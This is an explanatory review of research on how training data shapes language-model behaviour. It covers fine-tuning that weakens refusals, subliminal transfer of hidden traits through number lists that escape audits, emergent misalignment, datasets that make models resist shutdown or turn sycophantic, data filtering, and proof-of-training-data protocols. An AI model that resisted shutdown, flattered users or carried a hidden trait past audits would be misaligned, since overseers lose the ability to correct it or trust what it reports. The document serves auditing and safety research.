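The researchers wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions, then had a model make them more challenging. Because the questions were not a sample of what users ask, the percentages are weak evidence of how often the problem would appear in ordinary use. Similar wording accounts for part of the effect. When the researchers rephrased the privacy questions, the rate of misaligned answers fell but stayed well above its original level.

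The effect also appeared with an existing dataset. Dolly is a widely used public collection of instructions and answers, and 391 of its examples involve choosing among options, such as which foods to prefer on a keto diet. Fine-tuning on these examples made models more likely to discriminate between groups of people than fine-tuning on 391 random Dolly examples did. One model, asked how to hire fairly and avoid age stereotypes, recommended favouring younger applicants. Few auditors would think to remove diet questions to prevent this.

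### Why general safety examples do not fix it

Bakman and colleagues trace the problem to the models' activations. Before fine-tuning, the training and test questions in a domain already produced similar activations, perhaps because the questions have a similar structure. Fine-tuning then changes the weights, and the same change applies to every question. If a layer multiplies the activations h by a matrix of weights W, changing W by ΔW changes the layer's output by

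h · ΔW

The model's answers to two questions with similar values of h therefore change in similar ways. If that change leads the model to recommend keeping data from a wildlife survey, it can also lead the model to recommend keeping data from a smart home.

Two experiments support this account. In one, the researchers measured the average change that fine-tuning had made to the model's activations on the training questions. Adding this change to the original model's activations on the test questions produced far more misaligned answers than adding a random change. In the other, they made the activations on the training questions less similar to those on the test questions during fine-tuning, which reduced misalignment in most settings. These models also learned the training data somewhat less well, with an average final loss of 1.32 instead of 0.94, so weaker learning may explain part of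 the reduction.

A common precaution is to mix general safety examples into the fine-tuning data. The researchers added up to 4,000 of them to the 1,000 examples about research data, and misalignment on the privacy questions remained high. However, 50 good answers to privacy questions brought it back to its original level. Gender equality required only 25 good answers, and physical safety required between 10 and 50, depending on the model. Questions from a general safety test produced activations much less like those of the training questions, which suggests that training on general safety examples may do little to change how a model handles a question about a smart home.

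The remedy takes little work once somebody knows which setting to protect. But an auditor reading about wildlife recordings would first have to think of smart homes as a setting to protect, and Bakman and colleagues offer no method for finding the vulnerable settings in advance.

### Harmless fine-tuning that weakens refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on versions of the general-purpose datasets Dolly and Alpaca that contained no safety-related questions. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests. Both models fulfilled a substantially larger share of these requests after fine-tuning on either dataset than before.

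The size of the increase depended partly on chance. The researchers fine-tuned five copies of the Llama model on Dolly, changing only the random seed. After four passes through the data, one copy had a harmfulness score of 0.73 and another had 0.82. Some of that gap comes from randomness in how models generate answers, because the score also varied when the researchers tested a single model repeatedly. Even so, one copy would have passed a limit of 0.75 and another would have failed, although both had trained on the same file.

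Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the content of the answers mattered or only the act of fine-tuning. They kept the questions, replaced the human-written answers with ones the Llama model had written itself, and fine-tuned the model on those. Harmfulness rose much less, and with the Dolly questions it even fell at first. They conclude that the damage is related to how new the answers are to the model. If so, an auditor cannot judge the risk from the answers alone, because text that is new to one model may be close to what another would have written.

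### Number lists that pass on a preference

In subliminal learning, the effect of a dataset depends even more on which model trains on it. Cloud and colleagues first described the phenomenon in 2025, and Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, follow their procedure closely:

1. They take a language model and give it a preference, for example by instructing it that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
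2. They ask the teacher to continue short sequences of numbers. In one case it added 325, 418 and 512.
3. They discard any response that contains anything except whole numbers below 1,000 in the requested format, and keep 30,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on these lists. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

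The student model often names the teacher's favourite animal. When both models were Llama-3.1-8B, the student did so almost every time for some animals. An audit of the lists would find no mention of owls, no personal information and no copyrighted prose.

The explanation starts from the fact that teacher and student are nearly the same network. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + Δ, where Δ is the change that gave the teacher its preference. If Δ is small, the two models' outputs for an input x differ by about J(x)·Δ, where J(x) describes how the output responds to each weight. When the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step d is proportional to

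d ≈ average of J(x)ᵀ · J(x) · Δ

This is the formula that Madl (2026) gives in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*. To see whether the step takes the student towards the teacher, we can multiply it by Δ:

Δᵀ · d ≈ average of |J(x) · Δ|²

A square cannot be negative, so the first step moves the student towards the teacher or sideways, whatever the inputs are about. If the student had started from unrelated weights, the difference between the outputs would not be J(x)·Δ, and this guarantee would not hold.

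The argument strictly applies only when the student takes one small training step towards the full output of a teacher whose weights have changed. In many of the experiments, the teacher has the student's own weights plus an instruction, and the student trains on sampled numbers for thousands of steps. The argument makes those results less surprising but doesn't prove they had to happen.

Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the connections inside a model that link an animal to a set of numbers are meaningful or accidental. A cat-loving model might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. An auditor could look for meaningful connections like this one, and other models might share them. Accidental connections would depend on one network's particular weights. The researchers added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should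 have weakened the effect if meaningful connections carried the preference, but the change in preference grew by a factor of 1.9 in Google's Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. The researchers regard this as evidence that accidental connections play an important part, but not as proof that they are the main cause.

### The same data with different students

If the connections are accidental, a list that affects one model should often leave another unchanged. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment in which OLMo and Qwen students trained on number lists from each other's teachers, which had a preference for cats, dogs or tigers. None of the preferences transferred. For example, the Qwen student named the cat as its favourite 2.0% of the time before training on lists from the OLMo teacher that preferred cats, and 1.2% afterwards.

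The effect also occurs with skills and ordinary text. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher that had learned to count the letters in words with 97.6% accuracy wrote answers to ordinary instructions unrelated to letter counting. Another copy of the same Qwen model improved at letter counting after training on those answers, though it remained far below the teacher. A Nemotron model did not improve, scoring 9.5% against 9.3% for a control trained on answers from a teacher without the skill. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

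Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that subliminal learning does not strictly require shared starting weights, so auditors cannot ignore synthetic data just because it came from an unrelated model. They trained thousands of students on number lists from teachers given a preference for an animal, using small Pythia models that shared some parts of their pretraining and not others. They then counted how many students became more likely to name the animal than every control student, whose number lists came from models with no added preference.

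| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer between different models occurred but was usually weak, and the strongest cases often followed long training that also damaged the student's command of language. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each token instead of from its numbers, teacher-student pairs that shared a model had no consistent advantage.

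Even checkpoints from one pretraining run responded differently to the same data. Tang and colleagues made a teacher from a Pythia checkpoint at step 85,000. Training on the teacher's numbers gave later checkpoints a stronger preference than it gave the step-85,000 checkpoint. A developer who tests a dataset on an early version of a model could therefore underestimate the dataset's effect on the finished model.

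Provenance records can still help an auditor. If a dataset contains synthetic text, the records should name the model that wrote it and any instructions it was given. Text from a model closely related to the student deserves more suspicion. But records can be wrong. Tang and colleagues had to train two models of their own because the published models that were supposed to have different starting weights had the same ones.

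### The same data with different training methods

The result also depends on how the student model is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. The students named the cat as their favourite animal 3% of the time when training could change all the weights freely, and 87% of the time when it could change them only through a very restricted adapter.

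The restriction works by writing the change to each matrix of weights as a product of two narrow ones:

ΔW = B · A

The adapter's rank is the number of columns in B. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so training has very few ways to alter the matrix. Here this limit promoted side effects, even though developers use low-rank adapters partly because they disturb a model's other abilities less. Penalties for large changes to the weights also promoted side effects.

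Feng and colleagues suggest that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple change that helps the student predict all the lists at once, whereas memorizing them gets more complicated with every new list. If training can change the student's weights only in limited ways, the student has to find the simple solution. More data should have a similar effect. With 500,000 different lists, students did acquire the preference strongly, even when training could change all the weights. Repeating 10,000 lists 40 times worked much less well. A full dataset can therefore teach unwanted behaviour even if a trial on a small sample of it looked reassuring.

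These percentages are close to the most each method can produce, because the researchers reported results at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference. Choosing the rate this way also explained why earlier work had found little transfer at the lowest ranks. That work had used one learning rate for every adapter, but the lowest-rank adapters needed a much higher one.

The text need not even come from a biased teacher. Feng and colleagues also studied a method that selects examples from existing public datasets of preferred and rejected answers. For a question p with preferred answer r⁺ and rejected answer r⁻, the method calculates

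w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

A developer can score each pair of answers in a preference dataset by how much an instruction such as "You really love owls" makes a model favour the preferred answer more strongly. Preference training on only the high-scoring pairs can produce a model that mentions owls more often. On one dataset, the result depended on a setting that controls how closely the model being trained must stay to its original behaviour. The model barely acquired the preference for owls with a loose setting and acquired more of it with a tighter one. Every pair came from a public dataset, so an auditor who had approved that dataset example by example would have no reason to object to the selection.

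### Testing for the wrong preference

An auditor who tests a student only for its teacher's known preference can miss a larger change. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular colours, animals or cities, trained students on the teachers' output, and measured how much more probable each possible answer became. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more probability than the teacher's favourite. Most often it was a related answer, such as green instead of emerald.

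In one case the teacher model favoured vermilion. By the end of training, its student was only about 1.2 times as likely as a control student to answer "vermilion", but roughly 50,000 times as likely to answer "red". A test for vermilion alone would have shown almost no change. These are relative gains, so "red" could still be a rare answer if it started out very improbable. The teacher and student started from the same checkpoint in all these experiments, so the pattern may be different for unrelated models.

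### Using the model to read the data

Auditors may still be able to foresee a dataset's effect. Feng and colleagues describe follow-up work on one type of dataset, a teacher's filtered answers to ordinary instructions, in which people and language models could often spot faint traces of the preference by reading. Where reading fails, researchers have tried to detect the influence by running the data through the model that will be trained on it. This goes beyond a data audit, since the auditor needs access to the model's weights and the result holds only for that model.

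Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, worked with datasets that shift a model's preferences towards pandas, the UK, Ronald Reagan or New York City without mentioning them. A keyword search found nothing, and neither did GPT-4o. The researchers then ran each dataset through the untrained model and averaged its activations at the last token of every example. Finally, they asked the model questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" and changed its activations while it answered:

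a′ = a + α · h

Here a stands for the model's usual activations, h for the average from the dataset, and α for the strength of the change. If the dataset leans towards pandas, the altered model should name pandas more often. The method took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. For Qwen3-14B, it gave these results:

| Preference | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
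|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are good. The third has the right direction but would have led an auditor to expect a mild preference instead of a near certainty, and the fourth has the wrong direction. The researchers also tried a range of values for α and reported the best result, but an auditor could not know which value was best before seeing the trained model. When the researchers used the method to predict how often models would give unsafe answers, it rated two sets of ordinary instructions as riskier than two sets of computer code. After fine-tuning, the models trained on either set of code gave unsafe answers more often than those trained on the instructions.

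Hadley and Gultepe looked at gradients as well as activations. For each dataset, they calculated how the original model's activations would have to change for the model to predict the number lists better. They compared the direction of this change with steering vectors, which are fixed changes to the activations that push a model towards a topic such as cats. When they used a steering vector to create the teacher's preference, the gradients pointed partly towards the right animal in Gemma and less clearly in Llama. When they used a written instruction, the gradients revealed nothing in either model.

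Activations revealed nothing in any of these cases, which is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' partial success, although the datasets and methods differed. Hadley and Gultepe add that they had the correct steering vectors for comparison, and doubt they could have identified the preferences without them.

Methods that use information about the teacher can do better. Zhao and Zhong measured how an instruction to love a colour changed the teacher's activations, then added part of that change to the student and recorded which colours became more probable. Across twelve experiments, these shifts correlated with what students learned in training, with coefficients between 0.35 and 0.81. But an auditor who receives only the number lists would not have the instruction this method requires.

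Madl examined when a check before training can be trusted at all. The check measures the angle between the student's first training step d and the teacher's change Δ:

coverage = cos(d, Δ)

In small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, coverage predicted the amount of transfer with a rank correlation of about 0.95. This relationship did not hold in language models. Madl trained students to imitate a teacher that favoured a particular name, leaving that name out of the training objective. The students still gave the name a probability of 0.40 on average, because the teacher also favoured tokens that the model represents in a similar way. This kind of transfer does not depend on shared starting weights, so a low coverage score is no evidence against it. An auditor could still find the unusually probable name by examining the trained student.

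Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false claims, was harder to catch, and four different audits missed it. Students acquired it at about 63% of its strength in the teacher, even though the training objective left out the words that mark agreement and correction. Madl concludes that none of the naturally occurring kinds of transfer in the study has a validated check that can be run before training, and warns that using a check on the wrong kind of transfer gives false assurance.

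All these methods work best when the auditor already suspects a particular trait. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a suspected trait. One teacher model produces datasets for different tasks, such as number lists, code and news summaries, and the researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each. The teacher's hidden trait should change every copy's weights in much the same way, while the skills for each task should change them by different amounts.

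Suppose three copies move by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 6 and 10 in the direction of some skill. The averages are 1 and 6, so the average change points mostly towards the skill. Dividing each average by the variance of its three values gives 150 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill, so the trait stands out. The full method does the same for all directions at once.

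Egan and colleagues tested a way to remove animal preferences from Qwen2.5-7B. They used nine datasets to find a direction in the weights, then used that direction to remove the preference from a model trained on a tenth dataset, with little loss of skill. When they amplified the direction instead, the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which would let an auditor identify the trait.

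The method always returns a direction, even when the teacher has no hidden trait, so someone has to examine what that direction does. For this reason, the researchers describe the method as a screening procedure. The method also assumes that the trait appears consistently across the datasets, and they have not tested it on behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, such as a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase.

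## Cases in which the data does predict behaviour

Many researchers believe that training data largely determines what a model becomes, and that differences between training runs matter little. Wang and colleagues, whose own forecasts from activations had mixed success, describe the usual assumption as being that architecture and optimization define how a model learns, while "data determines what is learned". A good theoretical argument supports this view, and in some experiments the data, or a model's earlier training, did predict how the final model would behave.

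### Why runs on the same data should converge

Let p be the true probabilities of the next token in text like the training data, and f a language model's predictions. The average loss in pretraining is then

L(f) = H + average of KL(p ‖ f)

H is the loss that would remain even with perfect predictions, because text is partly unpredictable. KL is the divergence that Fehlauer and colleagues used to compare seeds, and it is zero only when f equals p. Runs with different seeds therefore have the same target, and the models have less room to differ as they improve.

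Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, implies that if two models are each within ε of the lowest possible loss, the probabilities they give to any group of next tokens differ by at most √(2ε) on average. The limit is 0.2 for ε = 0.02 and 0.1 for ε = 0.005. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for real text, so nobody can calculate ε for a real model, but the bound shows why models with low loss should make similar predictions.

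The bound is an average, so some disagreements can remain. Defenders of the view can reply that most of them are noise. Jordan's image classifiers, whose errors were almost independent, showed real differences in error rate only at learning rates so high that accuracy began to fall. A developer who tunes the learning rate for accuracy will therefore tend to avoid those differences. However, *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports that averaging the predictions of several language models lowered the loss, even when the models differed only in starting weights or only in data order. The models therefore cannot all have learned the same function.

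Networks with different seeds can also develop in similar ways internally. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied a tiny transformer with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads. They measured whether small changes to each head that raised the overall loss also tended to make a particular token less probable. This gave 16 numbers for every token in its context. They then plotted tokens with similar numbers close together. Early in training, the plot was a thin band with little order. Later it separated into types of token, such as word endings, numerals and repeated sequences, and spaces and line breaks formed a fin on one side.

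The researchers trained three more copies with different starting weights and data orders. They found the same types of token in the same parts of the plot and describe the overall development as "remarkably similar". This is evidence only about elementary skills in a very small model. Any model of English text has to handle word endings and spaces, but it does not have to respond to a harmful request in any particular way.

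### Biases that follow the pretrained model

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tests whether fine-tuning data or earlier training determines a model's cognitive biases, or systematic departures from rational choice. In a test for anchoring, for example, a model chooses how much of a resource to allocate in response to two versions of a prompt. In one version, it must first say whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. Its bias score is the difference between its average answers to the two versions, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

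The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three seeds for each combination. They measured 32 biases in the resulting models, then scored how well the results separated when grouped by pretrained model or by instruction data. A score of 1 means the groups are perfectly separate, and a score close to 0 means they are meaningless. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028 and at random 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

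A score of 0.104 means that the groups overlap heavily. Some biases were also near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Averages over three seeds varied less, but their correlation with the scores of the developers' own fine-tuned versions was only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The pretrained model therefore predicts the general pattern of biases better than it predicts any one bias in a single run.

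The experiment also cannot show that pretraining data causes the pattern, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as data, and the researchers had only one pretrained copy of each. Someone predicting a new assistant's biases could learn more by testing other assistants built on the same pretrained model than by reading the instruction data.

### Narrow harmful data and broadly harmful answers

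Openly harmful fine-tuning data gives an auditor a much clearer warning. In the best-known case of emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes one explanation for emergent misalignment, which it studies in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, and post-training brings out a helpful assistant. An assistant that secretly adds security holes to a customer's code resembles a malicious character more than a competent one, so training on such code shifts the model towards malicious characters in general.

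Different harmful datasets can have similar effects. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, respectively. On 168 questions outside the training subject, the copies gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. They also ranked 368 attention heads by how much each contributed to the misalignment, and three heads were in the top five for all three copies. When they replaced the outputs of the financial-advice copy's top five heads with those of the original model, its rate of misaligned answers on a smaller set of questions fell from 50.7% to 12.5%.

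An auditor who found any of these datasets could have predicted the direction of the change before training, but would have needed experience with similar models to predict its size. All three copies started from the same checkpoint.

The auditor would also need to consider the context of the harmful content and the form of the text. In a control experiment described in *emergent misalignment and emergent alignment*, the users in the training data asked for insecure code in order to teach security, and the broad misalignment disappeared. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text linked to the internal features that drive the effect. They found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers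 generated from the same content did.

Data without harmful content can also cause the effect, as context confusion has already shown. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) collected human answers to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and training on the most upvoted answers caused it to a lesser degree. Reading the answers would have helped an auditor rank the two datasets, but probably not foresee that the better one would also cause misalignment.

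### A search for a better outcome from the same data

Zhang and colleagues also tried to train on harmful data without getting a broadly misaligned model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules that lowered the rate smoothly, restarted it partway through, or cycled it up and down.

Runs that learned the data better, and so had a lower training loss, were generally more misaligned. The researchers looked for the largest exception to this rule:

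D = the largest value of s(A) − s(B), over pairs of runs in which A has the lower training loss

Here s is a run's average alignment score, from 0 to 100. A large D would mean that one schedule had produced a model that learned the financial advice just as well but behaved distinctly better elsewhere.

With only 24 questions about harmful behaviour, D was 14.4 points. It fell to 9.1 with 50, 4.1 with 100 and 1.5 with 320. Most of the apparent exceptions therefore came from using too few questions. On the full set, the correlation between training loss and alignment was 0.84. On 200 ordinary user questions, D was 4.1 points and the correlation was 0.51.

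This is good evidence that the dataset, together with how thoroughly the model learns it, can determine the average outcome of fine-tuning. It covers only one dataset and one model. The researchers changed the learning rate over time but always trained low-rank adapters, and other changes can matter more. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a comparison by Drake and Eberstadt in which low-rank fine-tuning on insecure code shifted a model towards a misaligned persona, while full fine-tuning on the same data, from the same weights, did not.

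An average score also does not show which questions a model answers badly. Zhang and colleagues found that the original model's activations on a question could explain 20–50% of the variation between questions in the fine-tuned model's scores. However, they fitted this relationship to the fine-tuned model's scores on some questions before predicting its scores on others, and an auditor would not have any of those scores before training.

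### Predicting side effects by reading

The most direct test of a data audit is to give people a dataset and ask how training on it will change a model. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They first used automated searches to build 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each. Every dataset made a small Qwen model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or answering as though it lived in the nineteenth century. They looked for datasets that resembled ordinary training data and whose effects automated auditors would fail to guess. One dataset of everyday questions made the model apologize repeatedly when a user criticized it.

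The researchers then fine-tuned five other models on every dataset. In 72% of cases, all five showed the behaviour significantly more often than before. Ye and colleagues conclude that the side effects are largely properties of the data, which makes it reasonable to try to predict them from data alone. By contrast, the number lists in subliminal learning usually had weak or no effects in unrelated models.

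The effects that were hardest to guess also depended more on the model. Of the datasets whose effect the automated auditors identified, 84% affected all five models, compared with 53% of those that every auditor got wrong. Some datasets did not produce their effect again when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning.

In the human test, 21 machine-learning researchers made 168 predictions about 64 of the datasets, choosing each time from the eight behaviours. Many datasets caused several behaviours, so the researchers scored the answers in two ways:

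| Who predicted | Named any behaviour the data caused | Named the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| A frontier language model | 86% | 57% |

The scores in the first column overstate how well everyone predicted behaviour. Resistance to shutdown increased in 67% of the datasets, so always predicting an increase would have beaten the human experts. The language model often predicted an increase when it failed to identify the intended behaviour. Its 57% in the second column is more impressive, because a random choice would be right only one time in eight.

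All these predictions used the data alone. They covered the type of behaviour but not how often it would occur, and participants chose from a list of eight options, so they didn't have to think of the behaviour themselves. The datasets were also deliberately difficult, so experts might do better with ordinary ones.

### Forecasts that use the model's activations

An auditor who has both the dataset and the model to be trained can try persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice. In a simple version, researchers record the activations a while the model produces text with and without the trait, and subtract the averages:

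v = average of a(with trait) − average of a(without trait)

They then run each training example x through the model and measure how far its activations lie in that direction:

score(D) = average over x in D of a(x) · v / |v|

*Concept Influence* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues (2025) with showing that persona vectors can identify data that will give a model a particular persona, and combines the vectors with gradients to make them more accurate. A dataset with an unusually high score for malice deserves a closer look before anyone trains on it.

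The method can catch effects that someone reading the data would probably miss. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that, in the work that introduced the method, training on mathematics problems with invalid solutions also made models more inclined to evil. An ordinary audit of label quality would find the errors but would not reveal this effect.

The same work reports a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moves a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then shows the trait. That movement can be measured only after training, so the correlation shows that the vector tracks the right trait but not how accurate a forecast from the data would be. Wang and colleagues did publish forecasts, using average activations in a different way. They predicted that one Qwen model would name the panda as its favourite animal 23.2% of the time. After training it did so 63.4% of the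 time, so the forecast had the right direction but greatly underestimated the size of the effect.

Changing a model along a persona vector does not always have the expected effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites an experiment that steered a model away from the misaligned persona during full fine-tuning. Broad misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%, although each condition had only one seed.

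Any forecast also has to allow for changes in a model's preferences that would happen anyway. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked the probability that models would name particular animals while they trained on data from a teacher with no added preference. The probabilities rose and fell irregularly, and those that started higher fluctuated more, with a correlation of 0.83 in one type of data and 0.87 in another. An auditor could use this to predict roughly how much a preference will fluctuate, but not whether it will end up higher or lower.

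### Knowledge removed before pretraining

Training data is most reliable for predicting what a model will not know. A precise scientific fact may appear in only a few documents, and a developer can try to remove them all, whereas a model can pick up a general tendency from millions of documents.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of pretraining data to protect open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Their filter first searched for technical terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 papers on the subject. About 91% of pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern. The stricter version of the filter discarded the rest. A milder version, used in the last stage of pretraining, had a trained classifier that kept harmless documents the search had flagged. Filtering took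 less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering, and tested them on biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. The standard multiple-choice test was unreliable, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model does not see the options together. On that version the filtered models scored no better than chance, with no apparent loss of general ability.

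The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge at all. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker, but they expect good training material to be expensive and difficult to obtain.

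Filtering training data gives a weaker guarantee that a model will resist relearning the filtered knowledge than that it lacks this knowledge at release. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing information does not by itself ensure slow relearning, and show that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models can vanish or reverse.

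Even the narrower claim that the released model lacks the knowledge depends on how complete the filter is. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies accurate labelling as the main difficulty at this scale and notes that filtering fails if it misses half of the harmful examples. Unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens. According to *DETER* (2026), token filtering works better as models grow and tolerates some labelling errors, but works less well if the developer starts it late in training. An auditor would therefore need to know when filtering began as well as what it removed.

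Filtering also did not stop the models from using information they were given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A certificate based on the filtered data could cover what a model knows unaided, but not what it could do with a search engine. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful text, blocked answers from the abstracts but failed when the researchers combined the abstracts with further training.

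The results for knowledge do not carry over to behaviour such as toxicity. Earlier projects removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data, and some of the resulting models, after safety training, were easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise information to state a scientific fact but not to insult someone or try to help with a harmful request. It can pick up those tendencies from almost any large collection of human writing.

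Pretraining data can still shift such tendencies on average. In *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and part of the difference remained after post-training. This result concerns overall rates, as does the finding that the data recipe explained 49% of the variance in failure rates among the 150 safety-trained models. The researchers had expected the scores to fall, but they had to train and test the models to learn by how much.

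## Proving which data a model was trained on

An auditor who inspects a dataset usually has only the developer's word that the model trained on it. The developer may have added other data, skipped some of what it declared or started from an existing model. A false report would also undermine a legal requirement to disclose training data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a check called proof-of-training-data, in which a developer convinces a verifier, such as a regulator, that a particular set of weights came from training on a particular dataset.

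Choi and colleagues define a protocol as valid if, with high probability, the verifier accepts an honest account and rejects any false account that someone could feasibly compute. They offer their own protocol as a set of practical tests for other researchers to attack and improve, and do not prove that it meets this standard.

### A plan for inspecting large training runs

The protocol fills a gap in an earlier proposal for enforcing rules on AI development. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, compared the problem with nuclear inspection. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, and the same chips can train a useful model or a dangerous one. Shavit's plan has three parts:

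1. Software built into AI chips occasionally saves a copy of the weights in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, detailed enough to show how those weights arose.
3. Governments track sales of specialized chips, so that nobody can build up a hidden stock.

Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer for the training record behind each saved copy of a model. They could then enforce rules about the amount of computation, the content of the data or the hyperparameters. Shavit also lists rules about a model's benchmark scores, but an inspector would have to run the model to check those. The plan does not cover small training runs, which include most fine-tuning, and many chips already sold lack the necessary security features.

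### Why the record must fix the seed and the order

Choi and colleagues call the record of a training run a training transcript. It contains the data in order, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints from the starting weights to the finished model. Developers of large models already save checkpoints routinely, and a verifier can use them to examine one segment of the run without repeating the whole run. A government that repeated every run in full would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

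A list of the data would not prove what a model was trained on, because the same data can produce many different models. If developers had to disclose only the list, a dishonest one could also choose starting weights and a data order that made a false account of the training fit the finished model. Researchers have defeated earlier schemes for verifying training data.

The protocol therefore derives the random seed from the dataset itself:

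s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r )

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and ∘ joins strings. H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string that changes unpredictably if a single bit of the file changes. Publicly known procedures turn the seed s into the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later swaps one document for another, the seed changes, and the saved checkpoints no longer match the data order that the new seed produces.

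The last term, r, is a random number that the developer chooses, so that it can train more than once on the same data. A developer can train ten models with different values of r and release the one it likes best. The transcript of that model would be accurate, but it would not show how the other nine behaved.

### How a verifier checks a transcript

Most of the checks use a temporary effect of training. A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues measure this for an example d and a checkpoint W as

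m(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

In their experiments, m was highest on average at the first checkpoint after the model trained on an example, then gradually fell. If a transcript lists the wrong data for a segment, the jump should be missing. The verifier proceeds as follows:

1. Confirm that the last checkpoint is the model in question.
2. Hash the dataset to obtain the seed, and work out the starting weights, the data order and a set of held-out examples. Reject the transcript if the first checkpoint does not match.
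3. In each segment, sample about 1% of the examples. Test whether m rose more for them than for training examples chosen at random, and estimate how many declared examples the developer could have skipped.
4. Look for sudden changes in the held-out loss, and for segments in which the weights moved unusually far.
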